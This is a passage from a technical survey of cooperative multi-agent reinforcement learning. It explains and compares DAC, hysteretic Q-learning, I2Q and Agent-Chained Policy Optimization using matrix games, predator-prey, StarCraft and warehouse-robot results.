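- **Context.** A network reads the agent's last $k$ transitions and assigns them one of $m$ discrete contexts $c$. A second network has to predict the rewards and next states in this window from the states, the agent's actions and $c$, so training pushes $c$ to capture how the environment currently responds.
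- **Values.** The agent learns $Q_i(s,a_i,c)$ by Q-learning, with the inferred context attached to each transition.
- **Optimism.** It rates each action by its best context, $\phi_i(s,a_i) = \max_c Q_i(s,a_i,c)$. This also avoids a practical problem, since the agent can infer the current context only after it has acted.
- **Behaviour.** A separate, ordinary Q-function chooses the actions, because $\phi_i$ is unreliable until the agent has seen enough. An extra training term pulls this Q-function's action preferences towards those of $\phi_i$.

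In principle, taking the maximum over contexts handles chance better than distributed Q-learning does. If each context represents a partner policy, its value averages over the environment's randomness, and the earlier gamble would be worth 1 in every context. This works only if the contexts reflect the partners' behaviour and not lucky outcomes.

The values DAC learned in the three-action matrix game raise some doubt about this. In one of its four contexts, agent 1's values were 8.03, 5.96 and 5.95 for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The true rewards of 8, 6 and 6 require the partner to play $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ respectively, so no single partner policy could produce all three. That context seems to represent "the actions matched". Its maximum is correct here because the game has no randomness, but in a random game, a context that tracks outcomes could assign high values to actions that were only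 lucky. A longer window should help, because luck tends to even out over many steps.

Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. In the matrix game, DAC, hysteretic Q-learning and I2Q all found the joint action worth 8, while independent Q-learning stayed at 6. The predator-prey task, in which a lone attack costs the team a penalty $P$, separated the methods more clearly:

| Method | $P = 0$ | $P = 0.3$ and $0.5$ | $P = 1$ |
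|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | succeeds | fails | fails |
| I2Q | succeeds | does poorly | fails |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | succeeds | succeeds, with a lower final score | fails |
| DAC | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Li and colleagues attribute the lower final score of hysteretic Q-learning to overestimation. A neural network's random errors make some value estimates too high and others too low. A hysteretic agent lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, so it keeps more of the overestimates.

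On four StarCraft maps, DAC did better than independent Q-learning on three and about equally well on the fourth. Hysteretic Q-learning and I2Q did poorly on all four. The I2Q result contradicts Jiang and Lu, who report good results for I2Q on StarCraft, including on two of the same maps. Li and colleagues attribute I2Q's poor performance to partial observation, which its theory does not cover, but both papers used partial observations. The papers used different implementations and four or five training runs per method, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

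The window must be long enough to give a steady estimate but short enough to follow changes, and 20 steps worked well on the one map for which the paper recommends a length. Too many contexts slowed learning because each received less data. Li and colleagues also note that DAC needs data from a wide range of situations, which is hard to collect in complex tasks, and that the maximum takes a lot of computation when there are many contexts.

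### Choosing in a chain

An agent that uses a maximum assumes its partners will reply well. In Agent-Chained Policy Optimization (ACPO), Matsunaga and colleagues make the reply part of the model. They treat each simultaneous decision as a sequence of $n$ small steps:

1. Agent 1 sees the state $s$ and chooses its action probabilities $\varphi_1$.
2. Agent 2 sees $s$ and $\varphi_1$ and chooses $\varphi_2$. Each later agent likewise sees the probabilities of all its predecessors.
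3. After agent $n$ has chosen, every agent draws its action independently. The environment then gives the reward and moves to the next state.

Agent 2 has access to agent 1's action probabilities, but not to the action agent 1 draws. It can compute these probabilities without exchanging messages by running a copy of agent 1's policy on the state they both observe. Given $s$, all the probabilities are fixed, so the agents still follow a product policy.

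Each agent's value builds on the next agent's. With $\gamma' = \gamma^{1/n}$, so that $n$ small steps discount as much as one ordinary step,

$$Q_i(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i) = \gamma'\, Q_{i+1}(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i+1}) \quad \text{for } i < n,$$

where $\varphi_{i+1}$ is what agent $i+1$ chooses after seeing $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i$. Only agent $n$'s value contains the reward directly.

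In the per-agent MDP, agent 1 evaluates a change while its partners' policies stay fixed. In the chain, the partners' policies specify how they respond to $\varphi_1$, so agent 1's value includes those responses. The team can therefore leave an equilibrium that no agent could profitably leave alone.

The game with 5, 10 and 20 on the diagonal and −20 elsewhere, where independent and alternating learners got stuck at $(A,A)$, shows how. Suppose ACPO starts with both agents always playing $A$:

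| | Agent 1 compares | Agent 1 picks | Agent 2's rule after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 5 for $A$, −20 for $B$ and $C$ | $A$ | copy agent 1 |
| Second update | 5 for $A$, 10 for $B$, 20 for $C$ | $C$ | copy agent 1 |

In the first update, agent 2 works out its best reply to each of agent 1's possible choices, including $B$ and $C$, which agent 1 is not playing. In the second, agent 1 moves to $C$ because agent 2 will reply with $C$, and the team earns 20. A method with an entropy bonus also reached $(C,C)$ when both agents started with a probability of 0.6 on $A$ and the bonus had a weight of 5. With a weight of 1, it stayed at $(A,A)$.

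Matsunaga and colleagues prove that this form of policy iteration always reaches the team optimum when the agents store exact values in tables, and show that it is enough to consider deterministic choices. However, the last agent's table has as many entries as the joint table, because that agent needs a value for each of its actions after every combination of its predecessors' actions.

For larger problems, ACPO uses neural networks and policy gradients. The gradient of the team's return splits exactly into one term per agent, so all agents can update at once. But the version based on PPO simplifies these terms by treating the predecessors' probabilities as fixed inputs. This leaves out the effect of a change in one agent's probabilities on its successors' choices, and that effect is what allowed agent 1 to leave $(A,A)$. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this version, which is supported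 by experiments instead.

In simulated warehouses with 2 to 12 robots, ACPO delivered more items than MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on every task, averaged over ten seeds. Its lead was largest with 8 and 12 robots, especially on the smallest map, where the robots had the least room to pass each other. ACPO used MAPPO's settings without further tuning. When Matsunaga and colleagues removed the chained values but still gave each agent its predecessors' probabilities, performance fell to roughly MAPPO's level, so the gain came from how ACPO assigns credit, not from the additional input.

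The results on StarCraft battles are less clear. The table compares mean returns over five seeds with those of HAPPO and QMIX, a method that trains the agents' individual values centrally by combining them into a joint value:

| Battle | ACPO | QMIX | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.98 | 16.53 | 15.93 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 12.82 | 14.33 | 11.81 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 15.23 | 14.53 | 13.39 |
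| Terran, 10 against 11 | 13.98 | 13.50 | 10.57 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.52 | 14.61 | 10.77 |

ACPO did better than HAPPO throughout, but its leads over QMIX are small compared with the standard errors, which reach 1.43 for ACPO. On simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents, ACPO matched or beat the other methods.

The chain also adds computing time. Agent $i$ has to run the policies of its $i-1$ predecessors, for a total of 66 extra evaluations per step with 12 agents. ACPO took 23 hours to train 12 warehouse robots, compared with 16 for MAPPO and 82 for HAPPO, whose agents update one after another. With two robots, ACPO took 14 hours and MAPPO took 4.

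### What each agent must know about the others

| Method | Information about the others while learning | Information about the others while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed, hysteretic and lenient Q-learning | none | none |
| I2Q | none, apart from a common tie-breaking reward if there are several optima | none |
| Fingerprints | their exploration rates and the training iteration | the latest label |
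| DAC | none | none |
| ACPO | the action probabilities of all predecessors | copies of the predecessors' policies, or predictions of their probabilities |

If agents see only part of the state, an ACPO agent cannot compute its predecessors' probabilities exactly, because it does not know what they have observed. Instead, it trains a network to predict those probabilities from its own history, and this training uses the true probabilities. ACPO is therefore unsuitable for robots from different companies that cannot share their policies. Jiang and Lu, as well as Li and colleagues, give this case as a reason to learn without such information.
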